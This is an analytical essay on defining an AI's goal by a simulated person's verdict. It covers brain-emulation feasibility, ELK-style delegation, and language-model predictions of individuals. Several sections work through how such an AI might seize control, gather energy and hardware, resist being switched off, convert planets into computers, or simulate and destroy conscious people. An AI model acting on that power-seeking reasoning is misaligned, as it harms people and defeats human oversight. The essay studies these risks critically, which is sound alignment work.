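Simulating a person's brain would first require measuring it. The usual plan is to record the brain's activity while the person is alive, then map its connectome, the complete wiring diagram of its neurons and the synapses that join them. All current mapping methods work on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, image every slice, and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The person would therefore be dead before the simulation began and couldn't help check its accuracy.

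Zanichelli and colleagues list complete connectomes only for small animals. There are about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the adult fruit fly, researchers have finished a female brain of about 140,000 neurons and the whole central nervous system of a male. The larval zebrafish is next, and its imaging is done and correction is under way. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed block is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Software has detected 523 million synapses in it, but people are still correcting the tracing, and only for a small fraction of the neurons. The project took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse*.

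The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

Most of the labour goes into checking. The female fly brain took 33 person-years of human correction. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 20 million person-years, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Software is quickly reducing this labour. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1. The images would fill between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives, although new compression methods can shrink such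 data by a factor of up to 128.

Researchers would map a mouse brain before a human one in any case. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that correcting a mouse connectome would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, argues that new ways of enlarging tissue, labelling neurons and tracing them could cut this to about five years and $100 million. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) likewise suggests that the mouse brain might be within reach soon and calls the human brain a more distant goal. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* describes a US programme that aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, but only a lower-resolution one of the human brain.

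Recording activity is harder to scale up than mapping, because a living brain has to be recorded in real time through tissue that scatters light, whereas a dead one can be imaged over years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best efforts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of a roundworm, usually too slowly to catch individual pulses. In the mouse, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain. Human recordings of single neurons come from patients in clinics and cover tiny regions.

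### From a map to a person

A map can support surprisingly accurate predictions without recordings. In 2024, Philip Shiu, another of Zanichelli's co-authors, and colleagues built a model of the fly brain from the connectome and a prediction of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments in 91 per cent of 164 cases, even though it had no spontaneous activity and almost none of the chemical signalling that alters how circuits behave.

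That result is encouraging for actually running the simulation, but the circuits for feeding and grooming are well studied, and the answers were already known. A simulated subject who spends a century at a computer has to learn, remember and change their mind in conditions that no recording covered. Researchers don't yet know which biological details these abilities depend on. They can't reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections, and they seldom have both a map and recordings of the same individual's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a model can match some of the data for the wrong reasons, because different parameter settings can produce similar activity.

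Size alone has not been the obstacle for some time. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. One simulated second took 50 days, so a century would take more than 400 million years, and the program generated its connections as it ran because it had nowhere to store them. More recently, Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team has shown how a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on the European supercomputer JUPITER. A simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku draws on more biological data but is smaller, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. Neither machine can simulate a particular person, because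 no one has a map of a person's neural connections to load into it.

Several groups now hope to get around the missing data with "digital twins", models fitted to one living person and updated as new measurements come in. Ruohan Zhang of Warwick and colleagues argue in a review that measurement limits such models more than computing power does (described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). They propose combining detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical wiring, and scans of the individual's whole brain. Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful.

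A twin of this kind might be valuable in medicine and still fail as a simulated subject. If most of its synapses follow typical statistics, it may think like a human being but not like the person whose judgement the designers chose. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that resembles a particular brain more than it resembles any other. A model that merely imitates a person's outputs has a related weakness. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary, which can reproduce the writer's style and opinions but will probably invent a childhood memory when asked about one the diary leaves out. This weakness would matter throughout a long reflection, because almost all the questions it raises would be ones the diary doesn't cover.

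The essay in Asimov Press and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both predict that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. The two forecasts aren't independent, because people who worked on the 2025 report were involved in both. People who work on emulation also have reasons to be hopeful about it. If the forecasts are right, a team that wants to run the simulation must either wait that long or, as in the N-cycle plan, have an AI develop emulation for it. Using the AI might shorten the wait considerably, but the AI would be doing decades' worth of neuroscience, with whatever laboratories and brains it could get, before its goal gave it any reason to care about the people outside the simulation.

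## Can an AI predict the answer without running the simulation?

A team that uses the simulated human as a definition doesn't need an emulation, but its AI must have useful beliefs about a verdict that nobody has computed. Logical induction shows that such beliefs can be coherent. The first point on which supporters of the two uses disagree is whether the beliefs would be useful in this case.

### The hash objection

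In the 2012 discussion, one reader slightly changed the definition to challenge Christiano's assumption that a U-maximizer can do any reasoning people can do.

The original definition contains the brain data, D, and defines H as the model that a brute-force search finds to explain D. The reader replaced D with a cryptographic hash of D. A hash function turns a file into a string of random-looking bits. Computing the hash is quick, but the only known way to recover the file from a good hash is to try one file after another. The altered definition therefore starts with an extra instruction to go through all possible files until one has this hash, call that file D, and continue as before.

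The hash must be long enough that only one file matches it. If D has n bits and the hash has k bits, about 2^(n − k) other files of the same length will share the hash by chance. An ordinary 256-bit hash of a large brain scan would match a huge number of wrong files, so the hash needs to be slightly longer than the scan. If k = n + 100, the chance that any wrong file matches is about 1 in 10^30. The search then recovers D, and the later steps and the value of U don't change.

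People who know where the hash came from can still infer that torture probably scores badly on U. An AI that has only the formula can't infer this, because the hash looks like random bits and trying every possible file of even 300 bits would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The reader concluded that we can't safely assume the AI will share all of our inferences about U.

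Christiano replied that the AI can learn about H by watching people or asking them. The reader objected that the AI would first have to realise that the symbols in its goal have something to do with the people it is watching. The reader also wondered what the AI would ask, and how anyone could answer, since nobody knows how to define "torture" in the goal's formal terms.

The hash is the easier part of the objection to answer. People know more than the AI in the example only because they know where the hash came from, and someone can tell the AI. If the laboratory kept the scan, the AI can hash it and see that the result matches. Even without the scan, a record stating that the hash came from a scan of a particular volunteer is evidence about what the search would find. People learn mathematical facts from physical evidence in the same way whenever they trust a calculator. The objection therefore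 works only against an AI that has the formula alone and can't gather evidence from the world.

The AI still needs a way to treat physical evidence as evidence about mathematics. Christiano called this the "sketchy part" of his reply. He imagined an AI that assumes its surroundings are drawn from a universal distribution, which gives more probability to worlds that short programs can generate, and then draws conclusions about pure mathematics from what it sees. He wasn't sure that existing versions of updateless decision theory could support those conclusions, but he expected a properly formulated version to do so.

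The reader's more practical worry was about the original definition, where the brain data is in plain view. The reader thought it implausible that an AI could turn a mass of neuroimaging data into a usable model of a human if it started with computing power within about a factor of a hundred of what an ordinary emulation needs. The reader admitted that this was an intuition, not a strong argument. It also looks weaker now, because language models have learned a great deal about people from text, without any brain data. An AI today might well have a good model of people before anyone gives it a formula, though it would still have to recognise that the formula describes a person.

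The AI doesn't have to be certain of this link. Let p be the probability that it gives to H being like the people it can see. Suppose that if the link holds, treating people well raises U by 1, and if it doesn't, ignoring people raises U by c, because the AI can then use their resources for something else. The AI treats people well if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

p > c / (1 + c).

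A probability of 1 per cent is enough if c is 0.01, but the AI needs more than 50 per cent if c is 1. An AI with no idea that its goal involves people would treat them as obstacles.

Participants in 2012 disagreed about what an AI that understood too little would do. One thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of U could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything, and worried more that an AI with realistic computing power wouldn't manage to do anything. Another feared the definition was so complicated that the AI would never get past an initial destructive phase and would consume the universe without producing anything of value.

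### Goals that an AI can learn to estimate

In a later online exchange with Christiano, a researcher developing a rival scheme tried to say exactly which goals an AI could learn to estimate. The researcher used the idea of an optimal predictor, which is an efficient method for estimating a function. As the problems get larger, no other efficient method can beat it on average.

Every function has an optimal predictor, but the predictor may need what complexity theorists call advice, which is extra information that someone has to work out in advance and build into the program. Producing this information generally takes as much computation as the function itself. An AI with an arbitrarily complicated goal could therefore exist, but nobody could build it, because they would first have to do the computation that the AI was supposed to avoid.

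Some functions don't need advice, because people can generate practice questions together with their answers and train a predictor on them. This can be easy even when answering the questions is hard. For example, no computer today can factor a typical product of two 300-digit primes, but anyone can create a factoring problem with a known answer by choosing two such primes and multiplying them. The researcher called these functions "generatable" and suspected that any goal people could feasibly give an AI must belong to this class or one like it. A predictor trained this way may still be inaccurate. On factoring problems, it would do as well as any efficient method can, but all efficient methods may do poorly.

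Nobody can generate practice questions for U, because each would have to pair a person with what that person really concluded after a thousand years at an unlimited computer. The researcher also saw no structure in the simulation that an AI could exploit as a shortcut. To the AI, it is an arbitrary program that needs far too much computation to run and eventually outputs some bits.

Even membership in the right class might not help, because complexity classes describe how the computation required grows with the size of the input and leave out any fixed amount. A method that takes n² steps plus a constant larger than the number of atoms in the universe still counts as efficient. For U, the constant is the number of steps in the simulation, S. The researcher considered a lucky case in which some predictor works without advice for every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.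 The AI would then need only some power of log S steps. On Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating a century of one brain, including its chemical concentrations, takes about 3.2 × 10^34 operations. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 115, so a predictor that took (log S)³ steps would need only about 1.5 million.

However, the researcher thought such a predictor was unlikely to exist. H also isn't limited to a century of ordinary thought. If H ran a computation of 2^(2^100) steps, log S alone would be about 1.3 × 10^30. An AI with this goal might never get started in practice, even if it could in theory improve itself without limit.

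Christiano agreed that no known technique could give an AI such an abstract goal, partly because nobody can compute U to give the AI feedback. He considered the approach "at best plan B", a fallback if nothing with more direct feedback worked. But he didn't accept that it was impossible in principle, because people can already pursue goals they can't compute. Someone who wanted to maximise the output of an elaborate reflective process could stay alive, gather resources and study the process as competently as anyone else.

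The researcher replied that people can do this only for very special goals. Human intuition about formal mathematics comes from experience with proofs, so it should be reliable only for statements with short proofs or disproofs. Christiano answered that the AI needs to perform very well only on short-term problems such as gathering resources. For everything else, it only needs to try to maximise the process's output as well as it can.

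This seems to answer the claim that prediction is impossible. The complexity argument is about what an AI could learn for a whole class of functions, and one person's verdicts might be unusually easy to estimate. For example, the number of primes below an enormous bound is easy to estimate, although nobody can compute it exactly. But the argument does rule out any general guarantee, and "as well as it can" is a low standard. An AI that gathers resources while it waits for a better idea of U already has to know which ways of gathering them people would condemn.

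Christiano added that knowing exactly what someone wants may not be enough to score an action. Suppose the person strongly objects to any output that contains a secret message. A well-hidden message looks like random noise, so an AI that knew this preference exactly still couldn't tell whether a given output contained one. But it might know that certain ways of producing outputs plant such messages, and avoid those.

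### Delegating to tomorrow's self

In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues rebuilt the definition in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to make an AI truthfully report what it knows. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The cameras might still show the diamond after a thief has taken it, and the owners want the AI to tell them if it knows the diamond is gone. The proposed definition starts by assuming researchers have solved this problem, at least for clear questions about things people already understand.

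A person today may be unable to answer questions such as "How good are the long-term consequences of this plan?" They may lack the concepts to judge whether some alien form of life matters morally, for instance. But they can judge what happens to them over the next 24 hours. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts one version of the person tomorrow if it locks the door and another if it doesn't, and the person can ask what happened to each. If one missed a meal and the other didn't, the person will probably prefer to hand over the decision to the one who ate.

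The person picks a favourite, H₁, from all the people in all the futures that the AI is considering. The AI then predicts whom H₁ would pick, and calls that person H₂. If V(h, h′) is how much h would like to delegate to h′, each step is

Hₜ₊₁ = the h′ with the highest V(Hₜ, h′).

After many steps the chain reaches a final delegate, H-limit, and the AI chooses the action it predicts H-limit would like best. Each delegate makes only a local judgement, but the later ones have had time to grow wiser and can understand questions the first person couldn't. In a realistic version the future is uncertain, so each step would pick a probability distribution over delegates. The designers don't yet know exactly how to combine the delegates' opinions.

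Christiano later explained that his main concern with the 2012 version was that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser concern was that it relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who might reach different or worse conclusions. The new version requires only easy predictions about people, plus the predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

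The redesign also avoids the hash objection, because its questions are about the people around the AI from the start and the AI no longer has to connect a formula with them. But it introduces the problem the report is mainly about. An AI may describe the world in terms quite unlike ours, so someone must make sure that its answers about "safe" and "fed" reflect whether people really are safe and fed, not just what a human observer would believe.

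*Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that the AI needs to know very little about what the later delegates want, even though the chain may look harder to predict than a single person. The AI has to keep people safe, acquire influence that they can use in many ways, and let them use it once they have worked out what they want. An AI with bad goals would also have to plan for future copies of itself, which would gather resources for still later copies. If it can reason about that sequence, an equally capable AI with good goals should be able to reason about a sequence of people. The AI with good goals would have the extra work of understanding what people mean by safety and how they want to develop.

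This argument assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI competes for influence, and that people are content with an AI that mostly waits for them to decide what is good. It also assumes that the AI and the people are capable of reasoning at least as complex as the report's. If no AI can acquire long-term influence, the designers don't mind, because hostile AIs can't acquire it either and the designers' AI can concentrate on the near term.

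Small mistakes could still add up. With one handover a day, a century takes about 36,500 steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the chain irreversibly wrong, the chain would stay on course only about 2.6 per cent of the time. At 1 in a million, it would stay on course about 96 per cent of the time. This calculation ignores the possibility that later delegates might correct some mistakes. The report treats this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, since people already rely on each day's self to look after the next.

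One critic pointed out that the chain may lead to people the AI has no reason to understand. The delegates choose among all the futures under consideration, so after enough steps they may pick someone in a very unlikely one. A power-seeking AI only needs to be good at predicting likely futures, and an unlikely world might be strange in ways that make its inhabitants hard to predict. Christiano answered that he meant delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. Very alien people worried him too, because they might behave strangely and would be harder for the AI to reason about. He added that the AI would reason about distant delegates only in the abstract and couldn't predict any of their statements in detail.

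That answer describes the delegates he wants, but the current rule doesn't ensure that the chain will lead to them. Picking a favourite from a vast number of possible people tends to select unusual people. The designers could limit the choice to likely futures, but that might exclude the wisest delegate.

The critic also asked how anyone would get H-limit's opinion about today's decision, since H-limit is busy with a life of their own. Putting a copy of H-limit in a virtual room and explaining the decision would bring back the artificial setting that the redesign was meant to avoid. Christiano wanted to ask each delegate only what they want for their own future. If the AI found that it couldn't give them that future because it had gathered too little influence earlier, it would go back and consider a different plan. He conceded that the strongest form of this idea probably fails. A delegate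 might realise that something in their past was bad and keep quiet about it, because with a better past they would never have existed.

Protecting people from subtle manipulation makes the AI's task even harder. In one of the report's examples, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes their life to making paperclips. The change doesn't seem wrong to them. The proposed remedy is to compare many futures that looked equally good to the person beforehand, such as futures in which they saw other advertisements. If they care about paperclips in only one of these futures, the AI should distrust it. This comparison requires the AI to predict many futures that won't happen, including what other AIs might have done in them, and the report says it is very unclear whether one can ask an AI such questions.

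Averaging over futures can also give the wrong answer. If people slowly went mad in most possible atmospheres, the average would mostly reflect madness, so the AI would need a further rule to prioritise conditions close to those people are adapted to.

By this stage the AI mainly protects real people while they think, and does much less guessing about where their thinking will end. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a later discussion, describes the hoped-for solution as no substitute for "people deciding how they want to reflect" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which produced the 2021 report). The redesign is easier to defend than the 2012 definition partly because it requires the AI to predict less.

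### How well language models predict individuals

Researchers have begun to measure how accurately language models can predict a particular person, a question these arguments leave open. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults, roughly matched to the population by age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their lives and opinions for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person would.

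*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses similar simulations to evaluate Canada's AI strategy, reports that in the original results the simulated people matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers. The survey covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds baselines. It tests 150 survey questions and withholds each person's answer to the question being predicted. The last column divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

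| Method | Answers that match the participant's | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% | 91% |
| Language model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
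| Smaller language model trained on other participants, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer scores 75 per cent, so a score of 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The interview and survey answers take the language model about two thirds of the way from that simple guess to the participants' own consistency. But ordinary decision trees do just as well if they can learn from other people's answers to the same question.

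Studies in this field often use weak baselines. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) notes that several related studies compare their models mainly with other language models and simple guesses. Its own model had 12 per cent less error than a statistical model based on demographics when predicting how whole populations would answer new questions from familiar surveys. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares real people's attitudes to retirement with simulations based on demographics and on survey answers.

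Some researchers call such simulations digital twins, although they contain no model of the person's brain. Peng and colleagues had earlier found that simulations given little information about someone resemble a generic person more than the individual. Park and colleagues found the same when they used demographics alone: the simulations agreed with a generic simulated person 75 per cent of the time and with the real individual 61 per cent of the time. When they used interviews and surveys, agreement was 64 per cent with the generic person and 73 per cent with the individual. This is evidence that a language model can pick up what is distinctive about someone.

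The model did much worse at predicting what people do when money is at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error in the economic games was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting that everyone would make the sample's average choice gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The simulated players also chose more like people who only want to maximise their earnings, and adding information about the individual didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them under different incentives. This failure matters more for U than the success with surveys, because the simulated subject has far more at stake than anyone in these games.

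### Why survey answers say little about centuries of reflection

A perfect score on the survey would show that the AI knows what a person thinks now, but the long reflection matters because the person may come to think something else. Retesting people after two weeks is useful for measuring how noisy their answers are, but it gives them hardly any time to change their minds after careful thought.

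The model also had an easier task than a U-maximizer would. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Removing 80 per cent of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so a few relevant facts seem to matter more than a detailed description of the person. The most accurate model in the table had also learned from other people's answers to the same questions, and no such answers exist for a thousand years of reflection.

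The five experiments are slightly more relevant, because they test how people respond when something changes. The simulations got the relative sizes of the five effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92. But even with interviews and surveys, they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. An AI that overestimated how strongly each new argument moves a person could, after thousands of arguments, predict a conclusion very far from the person's real one. Five experiments are too few to tell whether the exaggeration is general, and all measured immediate responses.

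The results give some support to the modest version of Christiano's claim. Even a crude model of people will usually be right on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether torture is wrong. But an AI needs to predict the individual on questions where thoughtful people disagree, and the evidence on those questions is still limited.

Researchers could learn more by testing whether an AI can predict how people change their minds. They could interview people, ask the AI to predict what each will conclude about a hard moral question, and then give the participants books, time to think, and conversations with people who disagree with them. They could compare the predictions with the participants' views after a day, a month and a year. The AI should predict those views more accurately than the assumption that nobody changes their mind, the average change among the other participants,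 and each person's own forecast. If its accuracy fell slowly over time and its confidence fell to match, there would be some reason to trust its predictions about longer reflection. If it did no better after a month than the assumption of no change, there would be very little reason to trust its predictions about a thousand years of reflection.

A separate experiment could test the link between the formula and the people. Researchers could build a program from recordings of a simple system, such as a small animal or a machine, and give an AI a goal that refers to the program's output. The researchers would run the program themselves to learn its output, but the AI wouldn't be able to run it. In half of the trials, the AI could also watch the original system, but nobody would tell it about the connection. If the AI made better choices in those trials, it would have found the connection that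 the reader in 2012 doubted it could find.

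## Would the AI end up running the simulation anyway?

Defining an AI's goal by a simulated person's verdict doesn't require anyone to run the simulation, but the AI will usually do better if it knows the verdict, and running the simulation is one way to learn it. Even an AI that can predict the verdict fairly well may prefer to be certain. In the 2012 discussion, one participant granted that in principle the AI only has to reason about the program, but thought that in practice it might have to run it. If that took all the resources in the universe, the AI might use them all. Another reader added that the AI might find people's brains convenient for the computation.

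This objection challenges Christiano's main claim for U, that it meets the "not terrible" bar.

### From a harmless question to a solar system of computers

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion. An agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, and so prevents most of what people would have valued. In one of his examples, an AI has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Although the answer itself is harmless, the AI pursues it by converting the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

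A more modest goal doesn't solve the problem. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, since it might have miscounted or hallucinated them. Counting again always raises the probability of success slightly, and so does building more computers to look for mistakes. If nothing else matters to the AI, it never has a reason to stop. An AI that had run the simulation and read the verdict could also doubt the result and run it again on better hardware.

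Unlike these AIs, a U-maximizer lowers its own score by dismantling a planet if the subject would rather keep it. The Riemann AI loses nothing by dismantling a planet, because its goal gives the planet no value. For a U-maximizer, the simulation's verdict may not be worth the loss.

### What certainty is worth

In the earlier example of a valley that an AI could flood or protect, keeping both outcomes open scored 0.80 and the right commitment scored 1. If the AI runs the whole simulation and learns the verdict for certain, it will always make the right commitment. Let c be the cost of the run, as a share of everything the AI could otherwise achieve. The run pays if

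1 − c > 0.80,

so the AI should run the simulation if it costs less than 20 per cent of the achievable value. That is an alarming figure. If the achievable value depends on what the AI could do with a whole galaxy, the AI would be willing to spend up to a fifth of it on computers.

But the AI can learn about the verdict in ways that use fewer resources. Suppose it could question people who know the subject, study how similar people change their minds, and end up 95 per cent confident of one verdict or the other. Since it starts at 60 per cent for the dam, the evidence would point to the dam about 61 per cent of the time. Committing to the more likely outcome then scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. If gathering this evidence uses up 1 per cent of the achievable value, about 0.95 is left.

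| Plan | Score before costs | Cost | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both outcomes open | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |
| Gather evidence, then commit | 0.96 | 1% | 0.95 |
| Run the simulation, then commit | 1.00 | c | 1 − c |

The full run is now the best plan only if the resources it uses would lower the AI's score by less than about 5 per cent. Once the AI has the evidence, the limit falls to 4 per cent, because certainty would only raise its score from 0.96 to 1. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit would be 0.8 per cent. Whether the AI runs the simulation therefore depends on the resources needed to gather less demanding evidence, as well as those needed for the run.

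Evidence short of a full simulation doesn't always help. If a wrong commitment would be disastrous, scoring −10, the AI commits only when it is more than about 98 per cent confident. Evidence that leaves it at 95 per cent doesn't, on its own, change what it does, so the full simulation is again worth running at any cost up to 20 per cent. Such evidence is therefore least likely to replace the simulation on the questions where a mistake would be worst.

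The simulation also takes a smaller share of the AI's resources as the AI grows. Simulating one brain for a century, including its chemical concentrations, takes about 3.2 × 10^34 operations. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly what current AI chips manage, that would use as much energy as the whole world uses in about fifty years. The Sun radiates the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An AI confined to Earth would have a good reason to look for evidence that takes less energy to obtain, but an AI that had captured even a small part of the Sun's output could easily power the simulation. A patient AI might therefore leave the valley alone, expand into space, and run the simulation later, in which case the expansion is more worrying than the simulation.

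No AI can run the 2012 construction in full, because T has no limits. An AI can only run finite versions, which provide increasingly good evidence but never certainty. In the valley example, going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence adds 0.032 to the score, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.0072. An AI that knew the true cost of its computers would soon stop buying more.

### An AI that becomes friendly later

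An AI may not know how much harm it does by building computers, because that depends on how much the subject would mind losing whatever the AI turned into computers. A participant in the 2012 discussion coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for an AI that has the correct goal but doesn't yet understand it. The goal's definition is so complicated that the AI remains very unsure what the goal requires until it has done a lot of work. Meanwhile, it pursues things useful for almost any goal, such as energy, hardware and protection from interference, so it may cut down forests before learning that the subject wanted to keep them.

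The participant saw this as a matter of degree, because the less an AI understands its goal at the start, the more it tends to gather resources in ways that destroy what it will later value. Someone pointed out that an AI aiming at coherent extrapolated volition might also begin by destroying the world, since that goal is just as complicated. The participant agreed, but thought that designers who had some technical understanding of human values at launch might be able to prevent the destruction.

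An AI could realise that taking over the world would help it pursue U long before it realises that it should spare people. It needs to know almost nothing about U to see that control is useful, because more computers and more security help with nearly any goal. To see that it should spare people, it has to understand that its goal describes a human being who would object to their deaths. The earlier reply, that an AI clever enough to take over the world for U would do so without destroying anything, wrongly treats the two conclusions as equally easy to reach.

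By the earlier calculation, the AI spares people if the probability that its goal concerns beings like them exceeds g / (1 + g), where g is what it would gain by ignoring them if its goal doesn't concern them. Earth has about 0.2 per cent of the combined mass of the planets. If the AI can reach the other planets and values them only as raw material, it gives up about 0.2 per cent of that material by leaving Earth alone. Then g is about 0.002, and a probability of about 0.2 per cent is enough. An AI that can't yet leave Earth has nothing else to build with, and people might switch it off. For that AI, g could be close to 1, and it would need a probability of nearly 50 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest at the beginning, when the AI also knows least about its goal.

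The reply seems right about an AI that starts with a good model of people and recognises them in the definition, but it fails for an AI that starts with little more than a formula. Caution about irreversible actions would help the second AI only if it suspected that people, unlike ordinary matter, might be worth preserving.

### People inside the computation

Even a run that uses very few resources could do serious harm. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI causes through what happens inside its own computations. A very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious. An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might create trillions of these simulations, expose them to various stimuli, and destroy them once it had learned enough, as scientists do with laboratory rats. If simulated people matter morally, this could be equivalent to genocide, with many more victims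 than any genocide in history. Bostrom thinks that whether it is wrong to create sentient simulations depends a great deal on the conditions in which they live.

By that standard, a single deliberate run of the subject, in pleasant surroundings and good company, might be fairly harmless. But the subject may simulate worlds like Earth, which would presumably include famines and wars. One reader objected that no moral person would create such worlds. They exist only as a mathematical description as long as nobody runs the program, but if the AI runs it, the people in them may really suffer.

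An AI might also create people without being told to run a simulation. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* warns that an AI trying to predict the people around it may form models that are people themselves. He compares this with astronomy, where early models predicted the planets' movements with systems of circles that didn't much resemble the solar system. Later models tracked a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, and were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from disturbances in Uranus's orbit. The most accurate model of a person might likewise be a simulation detailed enough to have experiences. As Arbital, an online reference work, puts it, "the best model of a person may be a person itself", though not necessarily the same person. An AI that compared many such models might create a person for each one and kill that person when it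 rejected the model.

Treating the simulation as a definition therefore avoids this harm only while the AI reasons about the subject in general terms. The AI needs only a generalisation about human beings to conclude that the subject would condemn torture. But predicting what the subject would think about the valley after reading a particular argument in the fortieth year requires a model of how this one person remembers, reasons and reacts. Nobody knows how detailed such a model must be before it becomes a person. The AI also has the most reason to add detail where thoughtful people disagree, because generalisations are least informative there.

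Evidence that takes less computation than the full run could be worse in this respect. Suppose the AI becomes 95 per cent confident by simulating the subject for one week a thousand times, with a different argument each time. That is about 19 years of simulated life, which takes about a fifth of the computation needed to simulate a century. But it may create a thousand people and end each of their lives after a week, and it would still count as an improvement in the calculation about the valley because it uses less computation.

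Yudkowsky says nobody knows whether abstractions in the model would prevent it from being conscious, though it would be very convenient if they did. A part of the model labelled "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the whole system may still be sentient.

### Would U count the harm?

U might penalise mind crime. In the version where the simulated people score everything the AI does, they can examine its reasoning about them as well as its actions. They could give it a low score for creating people who suffer, even if nobody outside the AI would notice.

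Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that a run would create people whose suffering U counts, and that U would fall by d in that case. If the AI is already 95 per cent confident of the verdict, the run adds 0.04 to its score. If the computation costs 0.01, the run is worthwhile only if

q × d < 0.03.

With d = 0.5, the AI refrains from running the simulation unless q is below 6 per cent, so a modest suspicion that the simulation would be conscious is enough to stop it.

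However, d could be extremely small. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, one person's miserable century might count for less than a billionth. The AI would then run the simulation even if it were certain the person would suffer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter where Bostrom discusses mind crime, defends a similar trade and would count it as a qualified success if the AI committed mind crime only until it was mature enough to understand that this is wrong, because the benefits would be so much larger. Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone could say the future outweighs a few trillion deaths, but he insists the deaths would still be a grave wrong. The subject might agree with either of them, and U would follow the subject's view.

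The AI also has to learn about the penalty before incurring it. When a reader asked Yudkowsky why designers should have to solve this problem if the AI they are building could solve it, he answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Similarly, a U-maximizer might run a detailed model of the subject to find out whether the subject objects to such models.

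### Design choices that would prevent a run

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that can establish that a program is not a person. For a program x, the test f must satisfy

f(x) = 1 if x is a person, and f(x) = 0 or 1 if x is not.

A result of 0 means x is definitely not a person, while a result of 1 leaves the question open. The test can wrongly block any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Designers could combine several tests and let the AI run any program that at least one clears. A test that always returns 1 satisfies the definition but is useless because it clears nothing. Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial test to offer. A useful one would have to clear some complicated programs that model humans reasonably well. Butnaru, a LessWrong commenter, adds that running the test must not itself involve mind crime.

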